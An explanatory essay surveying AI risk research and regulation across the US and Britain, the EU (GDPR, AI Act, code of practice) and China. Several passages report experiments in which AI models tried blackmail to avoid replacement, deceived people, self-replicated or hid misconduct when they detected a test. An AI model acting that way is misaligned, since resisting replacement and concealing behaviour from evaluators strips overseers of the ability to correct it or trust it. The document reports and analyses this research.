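The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of superintelligence in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Hospitals likewise can't quickly turn patient care over to a new model. On this view, people will have time to adapt and can keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may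 do. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect accidents, inequality and concentrated power, but they want societies to become more resilient instead of restricting access to models.

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is convincing for hospitals but weaker for misuse, because a criminal can try a new model on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use it that day too. The argument is weakest for AI that companies use inside their own laboratories to build better AI, where there are few outside customers or regulators to slow adoption.

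Some researchers reject the choice between present harms and future risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, argues that today's systems can make other catastrophes more likely. If AI-driven misinformation worsens a dispute between nuclear powers, for example, that present harm raises the risk of extinction even though no AI has escaped human control.

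### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and prominent researchers' estimates of it range from effectively zero to 99 percent. Most of the people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10 percent answered.

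The answers formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees advanced AI as an agent that they may not be able to. The table gives the average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Other academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
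| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Overall, 77 percent agreed with the last statement and 43 percent called the risks overstated, so some evidently think the risks are exaggerated but still deserve researchers' attention.

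Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. For "instrumental convergence", 21 percent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew nothing beyond the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", 15 percent thought people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

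The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and calling the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The direction of causation is also unknown, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Around ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. Safety researchers know the vocabulary and worry a great deal, so this group could produce a weak correlation by itself, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

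Field's experiment counts against the idea that explaining the arguments would win sceptics over. Participants read one of four short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Their opinions barely changed, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but nothing in the survey shows that better-informed sceptics would change their minds. Whether participants knew the term also doesn't measure whether they understood the idea, since 51 percent agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

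### The balance since 2025

As models have become more capable, safety researchers have been able to experiment on them. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found no actual examples of AI seeking power. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm, and some tried blackmail to avoid being replaced. The scenario was artificial and the models had few other options, but there is now some experimental evidence for step 3 of Bostrom's argument.

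Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that safety and ethics researchers are both paying more attention to misuse, and that ethics conferences now publish work on jailbreaks and poisoned training data, which were once typical safety subjects. The two groups still approach it differently. When a company releases a model for anyone to download, safety researchers tend to ask what a terrorist could do with it, while ethics researchers ask who would be liable and who would hold power if only a few companies had such models. The new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds conferences for both groups.

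Concern about advanced AI has probably grown, judging by the 2026 survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Concern about present harms could have grown at the same time, since Roytburg and Miller's yearly total for the two fields together rose from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

There is little evidence on whether American, British and Canadian researchers differ. Britain had the best-known philosophical institutes, the United States has most of the large AI companies and many of their fiercest critics, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists warning of catastrophe, works in Montreal. But these are facts about a few institutions and people. Azmi and colleagues count publications in each country without comparing their arguments, and the London survey found no substantial difference between researchers in Britain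 and everyone else. Researchers also move between countries. Gyevnár was at Edinburgh for *AI Safety for Everyone* and at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh for *Bridging the Gap*, so in a count by country the first paper would be classed as partly British and the second as partly American, though the same two people wrote both.

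## Continental European research: rights, privacy and accountability

Legal scholars on the European continent usually start by asking which of an individual's rights an AI system could violate. The answer depends heavily on who uses the system and for what. For example, face recognition threatens people's freedom to protest when the police use it to identify everyone at a demonstration, but not when someone uses it to unlock their own phone, even if the software is the same.

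This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no fixed use. European scholars have therefore argued for years about what the law should require of such models and whether it should address the risk of losing control of them.

### From a census to the AI Act

In 1983 West Germany's Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law and recognised a right to "informational self-determination". The judges reasoned that people who fear the state is recording their activities may stay away from protests and citizens' groups. Data collection could therefore harm democracy even if nobody misused the data. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, gives the protection of personal data its own article, alongside articles on dignity, free expression, non-discrimination and the right to an effective remedy.

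The GDPR turned the right to data protection into duties for organisations, which must consider how likely their use of data is to harm people's rights and how severe that harm could be. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, similarly defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and counts harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that this definition comes from a technical tradition in which risk is meant to be calculated. That is harder to do for a loss of dignity, which has no agreed unit of measurement, than for physical injuries, which can be counted.

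Gasiola and colleagues think the two ideas can be reconciled, because the Act weighs interests in two steps. It first compares a system's possible harm with its purpose. For example, employers may not use software that infers their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The exceptions are just as intrusive, but protecting someone's health can justify them. The Act then compares what a rule would achieve with the burden it would place on companies and public authorities. The table shows the resulting sets of rules, with the dates that European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives for each.

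| Category | Example | What the Act does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Emotion recognition at work | Bans it, with exceptions | February 2025 |
| High risk: listed uses | Ranking job applicants | Requires risk management and human oversight | December 2027 |
| High risk: regulated products | AI safety component in a machine | Same | August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbot | Requires the provider to make clear that it is AI | August 2026 |
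| Minimal risk | Spam filter | Leaves it alone | n/a |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable language models | Requires developers to assess and reduce the risks | August 2025 |

### A hiring program

If a public hospital in Lyon wants to rank job applicants with a program built on a large language model, that counts as recruitment, which the EU AI Act lists as a high-risk use. Companies can often avoid this category by judging that their system poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people, as this one does. The program's developer must look for foreseeable harms, reduce them and make human oversight possible. Because the hospital is a public body, it must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the program.

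If 500 women and 500 men apply for a job, and a hiring program shortlists 50 women and 100 men, women are half as likely as men to get an interview. An assessment that compares the shortlisting rates would reveal this. It might also reveal that recruiters approve every ranking without reading the applications, or that rejected applicants have nowhere to complain.

The same bias would be hard to detect at a small company with ten applicants of each sex. The program would shortlist one woman and two men, which could easily be chance. Across 1,000 such companies, women would get 1,000 fewer interviews than men. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, warn of this kind of failure, in which one widely used model spreads the same bias through hiring, lending and content moderation. Most private employers don't have to do the rights assessment.

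The method also depends on the honesty of the people applying it. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever way of calculating risk puts its product in a lower category. If it multiplies probability by severity, for example, a 0.1% chance of a harm with a severity of 100 scores 0.1, while a 50% chance of a harm with a severity of 1 scores 0.5. A company could make a rare but devastating violation look trivial this way. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as putting severity first, though the Commission has not prescribed any method.

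Other dangers fall outside the assessment because they don't arise from the hospital's use of the program. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that the duty to assess rights does not extend to every cloud contract or partnership with a model developer, so the hospital's dependence on its supplier could go unexamined. The assessment also wouldn't cover whether the underlying language model could help a terrorist or resist being shut down, because these risks are unrelated to hiring nurses.

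### What the researchers study

Much of the privacy research concerns what a model retains from its training data. Nolte, Finck and Meding, for example, argue that a model can itself be personal data. Laws also give computer scientists problems to solve. The GDPR's right to erasure is a reason to study "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. *Position* (2025) examines where unlearning could help companies meet the AI Act's requirements. These examples don't show whether the law created the European emphasis on rights or reflects an older one.

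Researchers who study discrimination have a real case to examine in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority's risk model treated foreign nationality as a warning sign, and officials demanded that parents repay entire allowances over small mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Correcting the model would have removed one source of discrimination but left the harsh repayment policy in place, so an assessment of the software alone would not have covered much of the harm.

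Scholars have long disagreed about how much explanation of automated decisions the GDPR guarantees. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, then all at Oxford, argued that it gives people no right to an explanation of a particular decision. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé, in Pisa, read the same provisions as requiring information that people can understand. The EU's Court of Justice came closer to the Italian reading in February 2025. An automated credit check had prevented an Austrian woman from getting a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in intelligible terms, how her data had led to the result, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough.

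Human oversight raises the question of when a person has really made a decision. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on every credit score. In 2023 the Court of Justice partly closed this loophole by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

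Some work in French and German is more philosophical than this legal research. In a 2013 French article on "algorithmic governmentality", the Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns argued that statistical profiling lets institutions steer people by adjusting their surroundings, without addressing them as individuals who could object. Data protection offers limited help, because a profile may describe a type of person rather than a specific individual. The German Ethics Council's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023) examines whether handing a task to a machine expands or reduces people's ability to act. For example, a doctor who relies on diagnostic software may lose the skill needed to check it.

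Critics have also challenged the extinction argument in French. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, called the idea of runaway machine intelligence a myth in *Le Mythe de la singularité* (2017), and compared technology companies that warn of it to firefighters who start fires.

European academics also use their own languages to advise politicians and inform journalists. When the German parliament asked Hacker for written evidence, its questions covered the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and the outlook for the German economy. The day before the final deal on the AI Act, an expert at a German-language briefing held by the Science Media Center (2023) explained to reporters the two levels of rules the EU was likely to adopt for general-purpose models. Someone who read only English-language journals would miss this work, though no count shows how typical it is.

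### How "systemic risk" entered the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk, and companies that supplied an underlying model only had to cooperate with whoever built the application. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes how national governments, which take turns chairing the EU's Council, first excluded general-purpose AI and then brought it back in. The position they agreed in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, still covered general-purpose systems only in high-risk uses. A developer could have avoided the rules by forbidding those uses in its terms of service.

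In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on all "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build. That November, Germany, France and Italy resisted binding rules and proposed codes of conduct instead. Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), attributes this to pressure from the German company Aleph Alpha and the French company Mistral, which were developing such models. Bareis also objects that the proposal would shift compliance costs to the thousands of smaller businesses and public agencies that use the models. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued that exempting foundation models from binding rules would leave developers of the most powerful ones to regulate themselves, even though these models could pose serious risks.

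LAION, a German nonprofit that releases open datasets, warned in an open letter that overbroad rules could stifle open-source research that Europe needs for safety and sovereignty. The letter's supporters included the machine-learning researchers Bernhard Schölkopf of Tübingen and Sepp Hochreiter of Linz.

The compromise of 8 December 2023 on the EU AI Act created a new category, general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The term comes from finance, where it means the risk that one bank's failure will spread to the whole system. The Act defines it for AI as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. It presumes that a model belongs in the category if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Carey (2025), writing from Stockholm, argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turned uncertainty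 about AI into a legal category without resolving it.

### The fight over the code of practice

A code of practice was meant to set out which systemic risks developers should assess. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna and Yoshua Bengio. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed six risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The drafting was collective, so the early inclusion of loss of control cannot be credited to particular scholars.

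The list drew immediate objections. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". The company argued that carelessly deployed AI was more likely to cause widespread harm. For example, a bug in AI-written code might crash computers around the world, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had done that summer. It added that focusing on vague, distant risks favours big developers, which can afford elaborate compliance work. CDT (2024), an American digital rights group with a Brussels office, complained that the draft prioritised theoretical dangers over well-documented rights violations.

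Part of Hugging Face's objection is now weaker, because the final code does define loss of control and experiments such as Anthropic's blackmail test have provided some evidence of how it could begin. The point about careless deployment is still valid.

The later drafts moved away from what these critics wanted. The third, in March 2025, put discrimination and privacy on a list of risks that were optional to assess, but CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's preamble gives both as examples of systemic risk. The final code of July 2025 still requires every signatory to assess loss of control, but not discrimination. It keeps the automation of AI research only as one possible source of loss of control.

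According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters reasoned that a developer can't foresee every use of its model, so the companies that build applications should be responsible for violations of rights. This makes sense for the Lyon hospital's interview policy, but less so for a bias in the underlying language model, which the hospital can't inspect or retrain.

Hacker and colleagues trace the problem to the Act's wording. They conclude, reluctantly, that a risk is "specific" to the most advanced models only if those models make it significantly worse than older ones do. The risk counts if a new model makes it much easier to design a pathogen, but discrimination against women doesn't count if older models are equally biased, however many women lose interviews. They would prefer to define systemic risk by how much harm can spread, and to decide separately which developers must carry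 out the assessments. The EU's Digital Services Act already comes closer to this by requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on fundamental rights and elections.

Hacker and colleagues want discrimination and large-scale falsehoods to get the same attention as loss of control, which they do not ask to remove from the list. Martin Ebers, a law professor at Tartu in Estonia, objected to the code on constitutional grounds. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), he argued that a code may only clarify the law, and that the third draft required independent outside evaluations that the Act does not. His objection would apply equally to new duties about discrimination.

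### The law in late 2026

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. The package postponed the high-risk rules to the dates in the table, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Only one had appeared by October. From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

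The rules for general-purpose models were not postponed. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and fine developers up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) puts the new enforcement staff at 38. It remains unclear how much the code protects developers who sign it. Hacker and colleagues write that developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act, but European Parliament Research says that only formal standards create that presumption.

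Legal scholars disagree about whether the amendments went too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act overregulates and that the changes only bought time. Ebers (2024) had already called for regulators to weigh the benefits of AI as well as its risks. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, from experts and organisations, opposed the package, arguing that it went far beyond technical changes and bypassed normal democratic procedure.

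### Digital sovereignty

On 12 or 13 June 2026, Anthropic halted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently on the orders of the US government, which showed Europeans that they could lose the most capable American models overnight. News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) quotes the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as replying that Europe was an economic opportunity and "kein Sicherheitsrisiko" (no security risk). The interruption was brief, but Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, finds that it increased Europe's desire for its own AI.

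In the EU, "digital sovereignty" mostly means being able to choose, replace and regulate the technology that society depends on. It is close to technological sovereignty but adds the aim of enforcing European law on foreign companies. Dependence can weaken that enforcement. When the Italian regulator acted against OpenAI in 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and most people could manage without it. If hospitals and courts relied on a foreign model, a regulator might hesitate to act in case the company withdrew it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* therefore recommends that organisations identify their dependencies and a way to stop using a system before they adopt it.

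Europeans who want sovereignty disagree about regulation. LAION's letter used sovereignty as an argument against broad rules, while Bareis wanted strict rules to keep foundation models under public control.

### Sceptics, safety researchers and Britain

Europeans also disagree about advanced AI. MLex (2025) reports that in November 2025, 73 scientists from Europe, Britain and North America signed a letter asking Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to retract a statement that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. They said the statement relied on technology executives' marketing. AI has improved greatly since then, so the letter is better evidence of scepticism in 2025 than of what AI can do now.

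Other European academics want the Commission to take the most powerful models more seriously. Federico Faroldi, who teaches ethics, law and AI at Pavia and directs the research centre CERNAI, signed an open letter with Bengio, Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament. The letter urged the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk.

Britain belongs to both traditions. Its data protection law still derives from the GDPR, Wachter and colleagues wrote their paper on explanations at Oxford, and Lilian Edwards, one of Hacker's co-authors, works in Glasgow. But Oxford and Cambridge also housed the best-known institutes studying existential risk, and the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023.

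That summit led to the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat is partly at Britain's AI Security Institute. The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but no longer covers bias and privacy. Continental researchers nevertheless helped to write it. One of its two lead writers works at Inria, the French computer science institute, and Schölkopf, who had supported LAION's letter against overbroad rules, is a senior adviser.

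## Chinese research: social stability, security and loss of control

Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has written about AI both as a possible cause of human extinction and as a problem for local government. In *人工智能生存性风险* (2024), a Chinese journal article on existential risk, Yao and Zhang Ao trace the danger mostly to systems whose goals diverge from what people want. They say this could end in extinction, though they think obstacles remain before AI could become that powerful. In the newspaper article *The Development and Application of AI Technology* (2025), Yao and Qiu Li name employment, social governance and ethics as the three major challenges.

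Chinese lawyers, computer scientists, security specialists and philosophers mostly publish in different places, so a reader's impression of Chinese concerns may depend on the field. Someone who reads only the law journals may conclude that Chinese academics worry mainly about disorder, while the computer scientists' English papers, read alone, may suggest that they worry about the same risks as researchers in California.

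### Law, ethics and social order

Much Chinese writing on AI governance raises concerns familiar to EU policymakers. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *关于人工智能全球治理的分析*, an article in the journal of China's main science foundation, name data security, biased algorithms and ethical failures as the systemic risks of AI. One reason for the resemblance may be that they used 920 papers from Web of Science, which is overwhelmingly in English, to find out what researchers study. The article therefore partly reports what foreign researchers worry about.

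Chinese and European writers often list the same risks but disagree about who suffers the harm. In *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, an opinion piece on the Global Times website, Zhang Xin lists biased algorithms, misuse of data, privacy leaks, deepfakes, job losses, ethical failures and, last, loss of control over the technology. Zhang argues that these could disrupt the economic and social order and might even threaten national security. If someone faked a video of a bank's president announcing that the bank was insolvent, a European lawyer would probably start with the president's rights, while on Zhang's approach the main problem would be a run on the bank.

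Legal scholars in China also draft laws. In 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a model AI law that would require a permit for anything on a "negative list" of risky AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that more expert drafts were circulating in October 2026. China still has no general AI law, though a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that research into one was speeding up. The scholars' drafts are better evidence of what they want than of what the government will do. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that academics debate governance intensely but seem to have limited influence on policy.

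### Content security

China's binding AI rules mostly concern what systems produce. The government regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and required labels on deepfakes in 2022. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to assess their products, mainly to keep out politically sensitive material. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that controlling such content has been the main reason for the binding rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

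Under rules like these, a chatbot can fail for insulting an ethnic minority or for accurately describing the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Western researchers would call the insult a safety problem and penalizing the accurate description censorship, but Chinese regulators treat both as content security. Scholars who study how chatbots weaken official ideology are working on a problem that the state has already told companies to solve.

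The government has adjusted the policy to suit the economy. Its first draft of the 2023 rules was stricter, but the final version put equal emphasis on development and security. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) links the change to the leadership's wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. Regulators have also looked beyond politics. Rules described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* forbid companies from offering children virtual partners or relatives.

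Some of this work also helps against catastrophic misuse. A company that has trained its model to refuse questions about banned political topics can use the same methods to make it refuse questions about nerve gas. Chinese testing bodies already check how models respond to both kinds of question. The methods help much less with loss of control, because a model can refuse every forbidden question and still resist being switched off.

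### Technical safety research

Chinese computer scientists publish much of their safety work in English, on topics close to those of Western laboratories. One group built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests for whether language models will help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or psychological manipulation. Another group tested about 20 Chinese and Western models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Claude and GPT. According to Import AI, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, the researchers found some risk that models would help with CBRN weapons, and early signs of deception and self-replication. Models trained to reason at length were less safe because they were more capable.

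Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the subject over the previous half-year and identified 11 key research groups that had written a substantial share of them. Concordia released a new edition and an interactive website in July 2026. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, Concordia's database shows an increase from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026.

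Concordia's "frontier AI safety" covers much less than ETO's "AI safety". Concordia's examples are removing dangerous knowledge from language models, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". ETO counts 6,772 Chinese articles over six years. If the number grew at a steady rate, about 175 appeared each month in 2024, more than ten times Concordia's figure for the start of that year. Most of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research is therefore probably about making ordinary systems reliable.

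Concordia's figures show that loss of control and catastrophic misuse are established research topics in China, but not how worried the researchers are. A doctoral student might study deception because conferences favor papers on it. Foreign influence is also strong. At a safety event that Cognitive Revolution describes, speakers named research hubs in Britain and the United States as their models and credited the work of Apollo Research, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute. Concern among Chinese technical experts nevertheless predates this boom, and Singer and colleagues date it to the late 2010s at the latest.

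Some findings are uncomfortable for Chinese companies. Concordia, which runs its own tests of leading models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold.

### Security studies

Specialists in international security mostly worry about what states will do with AI. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理*, review the debate over whether military AI makes war more likely. They compare three remedies: borrowing from past arms control, banning lethal autonomous weapons outright, and setting norms for how the technology develops. They expect none to prevail soon, because too many governments, companies and other groups are promoting their own.

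Su and Jia (2025), both at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue against comparing AI to nuclear weapons in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*. Many people who fear extinction from AI make this comparison and want a global agency modelled on nuclear inspection. Su and Jia say that people who compare the two stress that both technologies are disruptive but ignore how differently they work. Enriched uranium, for example, is scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone can copy a published model. They also object to treating the United States and China as a new pair of Cold War superpowers, which leaves out everyone else.

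The argument is an objection to one remedy, and someone could accept all of it and still fear that advanced AI will escape human control. It would still matter a great deal to diplomats, because a proposal for an "atomic energy agency for AI" may meet resistance in Beijing even from people who take the danger seriously.

Chinese officials have given researchers another risk to study, the harm a rival's AI could do while working as intended. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times.

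### Philosophers on superintelligence

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gave one of the starkest Chinese arguments about superintelligence in a 2018 essay on the near and distant worries that AI raises. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Problems such as unemployment are serious, but people can manage them.
2. A machine that could reflect on its own rules and rewrite them would be a new kind of subject, with no reason to accept human authority. Its arrival could end human history.
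3. Giving the machine human values would make things worse, because greed and the desire for power are human too.
4. Developers should therefore limit what machines can become. Zhao imagines a self-destruct mechanism that any attempt to remove it would set off.

The third step challenges only one version of alignment research, since a model can learn to do what its users intend without learning to want what they want. The essay also assumes that the machine has something like self-awareness and desires. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on either, since even a system that only makes paperclips has reason to stop people from switching it off. If Bostrom is right, building machines without human desires would not be enough. The self-destruct mechanism would not help either if the system could build a copy of itself without one.

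Chen Yun's *AI 时代的数智治理* (2025) describes a stand-off between accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible, and people who want to solve the alignment of superintelligence first. Chen regards techno-utopia and doomsday as extreme stories that distract from what AI is doing to human beings. Chen fears that workers will again become appendages of machines, as they did in the early industrial revolution, and that AI will bring job losses and "technological feudalism". The proposed remedies include education that trains people to reflect, and Eastern thought as a counterweight to modern anxiety.

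Chen's concerns would be reasonable even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, which is a strength of the position. But calling doomsday an extreme story doesn't show that it is false. To do that, Chen would need to dispute a particular step in the argument for it, for instance by arguing that people will always be able to switch a machine off.

### Three prominent voices

Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, has been among the bluntest Chinese scientists about the dangers of AI. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings of existential risk.

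Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, approaches the same danger through institutions. Xue chaired the government advisory body that in 2021 published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control, and led the drafting of a paper describing AI safety as a global public good. Xue, Yao, Bengio and others warned in a 2024 *Science* article of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". A week after it appeared, Xue's school at Tsinghua posted a full Chinese translation, *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024).

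Yi Zeng made the case in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a newspaper conversation about why the world was worried about superintelligence. Zeng cited experiments in which models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and others in which they hid misconduct when they detected a test. Asked why this technology should not turn out well in the end, as others had, Zeng replied that no earlier tool could think for itself and exceed human intelligence. Zeng added that even a slight difference between a superintelligence's goals and human values could become catastrophic as the system grew more capable. Like Zhao, Zeng expects such a system to be conscious, which many English-language researchers would regard as a separate question.

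Yao, Xue and Zeng appear in almost every account of Chinese concern about extinction, but their statements can't show what most of their colleagues think.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025 several leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Its founders describe it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and more accurately calls it a "research network". Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry, and its listed address is at Tsinghua.

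Singer and colleagues trace its origins through interviews and Chinese documents. In 2023 Chinese scientists signed international statements on extinction risk, and China attended Britain's AI Safety Summit, where the British and American governments announced their institutes. Chinese experts began to want one too. By the second half of 2024, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai were apparently competing to become China's institute, and forming a network meant the government did not have to choose between them.

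The association mainly represents China abroad. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, it showed few signs of testing models itself, although some members did. Singer and colleagues think the experts involved are sincerely concerned about catastrophe, while the government probably supports the association more out of a wish to join international discussions. That wish may have given the experts an opportunity. France and India had announced their own institutes that January without mentioning that AI might be hard to control, so the Chinese body stayed closer to the original British concern about control than either did.

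A month after that analysis, the association hosted the first main session on safety at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about CBRN misuse at the session.

### The framework of September 2025 and its successor

Because TC260 works under China's internet regulator, its AI Safety Governance Framework shows which expert concerns have reached officials. Universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the second version. The framework is not binding, but TC260 turns such documents into technical standards quickly, and it published a draft plan for those standards four months after the framework's first version.

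The first version, from 2024, already said that AI competing with humans for control could not be ruled out. The second covered nearly 30 risks and, by Sheehan and Singer's comparison, went further in several areas:

- **Open models.** A defect in a model that anyone can download may spread to every product that others build on it, and criminals can retrain such a model for their own purposes.
- **Weapons.** Terrorists could obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.
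- **Work and learning.** Demand for traditional labour may fall sharply, and people who rely on AI may lose the ability to study, research and create independently.
- **Loss of control.** AI might seek power after a sudden leap in its intelligence.

Some of the countermeasures were weak. For open models, the drafters proposed little more than assessing more closely how flaws spread. On weapons, they worried about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and passes them to the model as it answers. One of their remedies was to remove dangerous material from the training data, which would not stop a model from looking it up.

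According to SESEC, the second version also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. A regulator assigns each system a level based on how intelligent it is, what it does and how many people use it. Hong Yanqing, the law professor who praised the attention to extreme risks, wrote that the drafters had brought "existential risks" into policy. One of Hong's two examples was people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, so Hong's category covers more than loss of control over AI.

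In the spring of 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting. TC260's priorities for the year were more ordinary and included personal data protection and AI agent safety.

The third version of the framework replaced the second on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, TC260 says AI is already improving itself at an accelerating pace, and asks whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. TC260 calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk, and on the same page makes promoting innovation the first priority.

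### Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* essay

Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference for the first time in July 2026. In his speech, he called for attention to risks within AI systems and from their wider effects, and said AI should "always remain under human control". He asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the gap between countries is growing.

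In Chinese politics, "controllable" often means free of foreign suppliers, but "under human control" can hardly mean that. Xue's advisory body had used much the same phrase in 2021. The similarity suggests that an idea from academic circles had become safe for a leader to repeat, though it doesn't prove that academics persuaded Xi.

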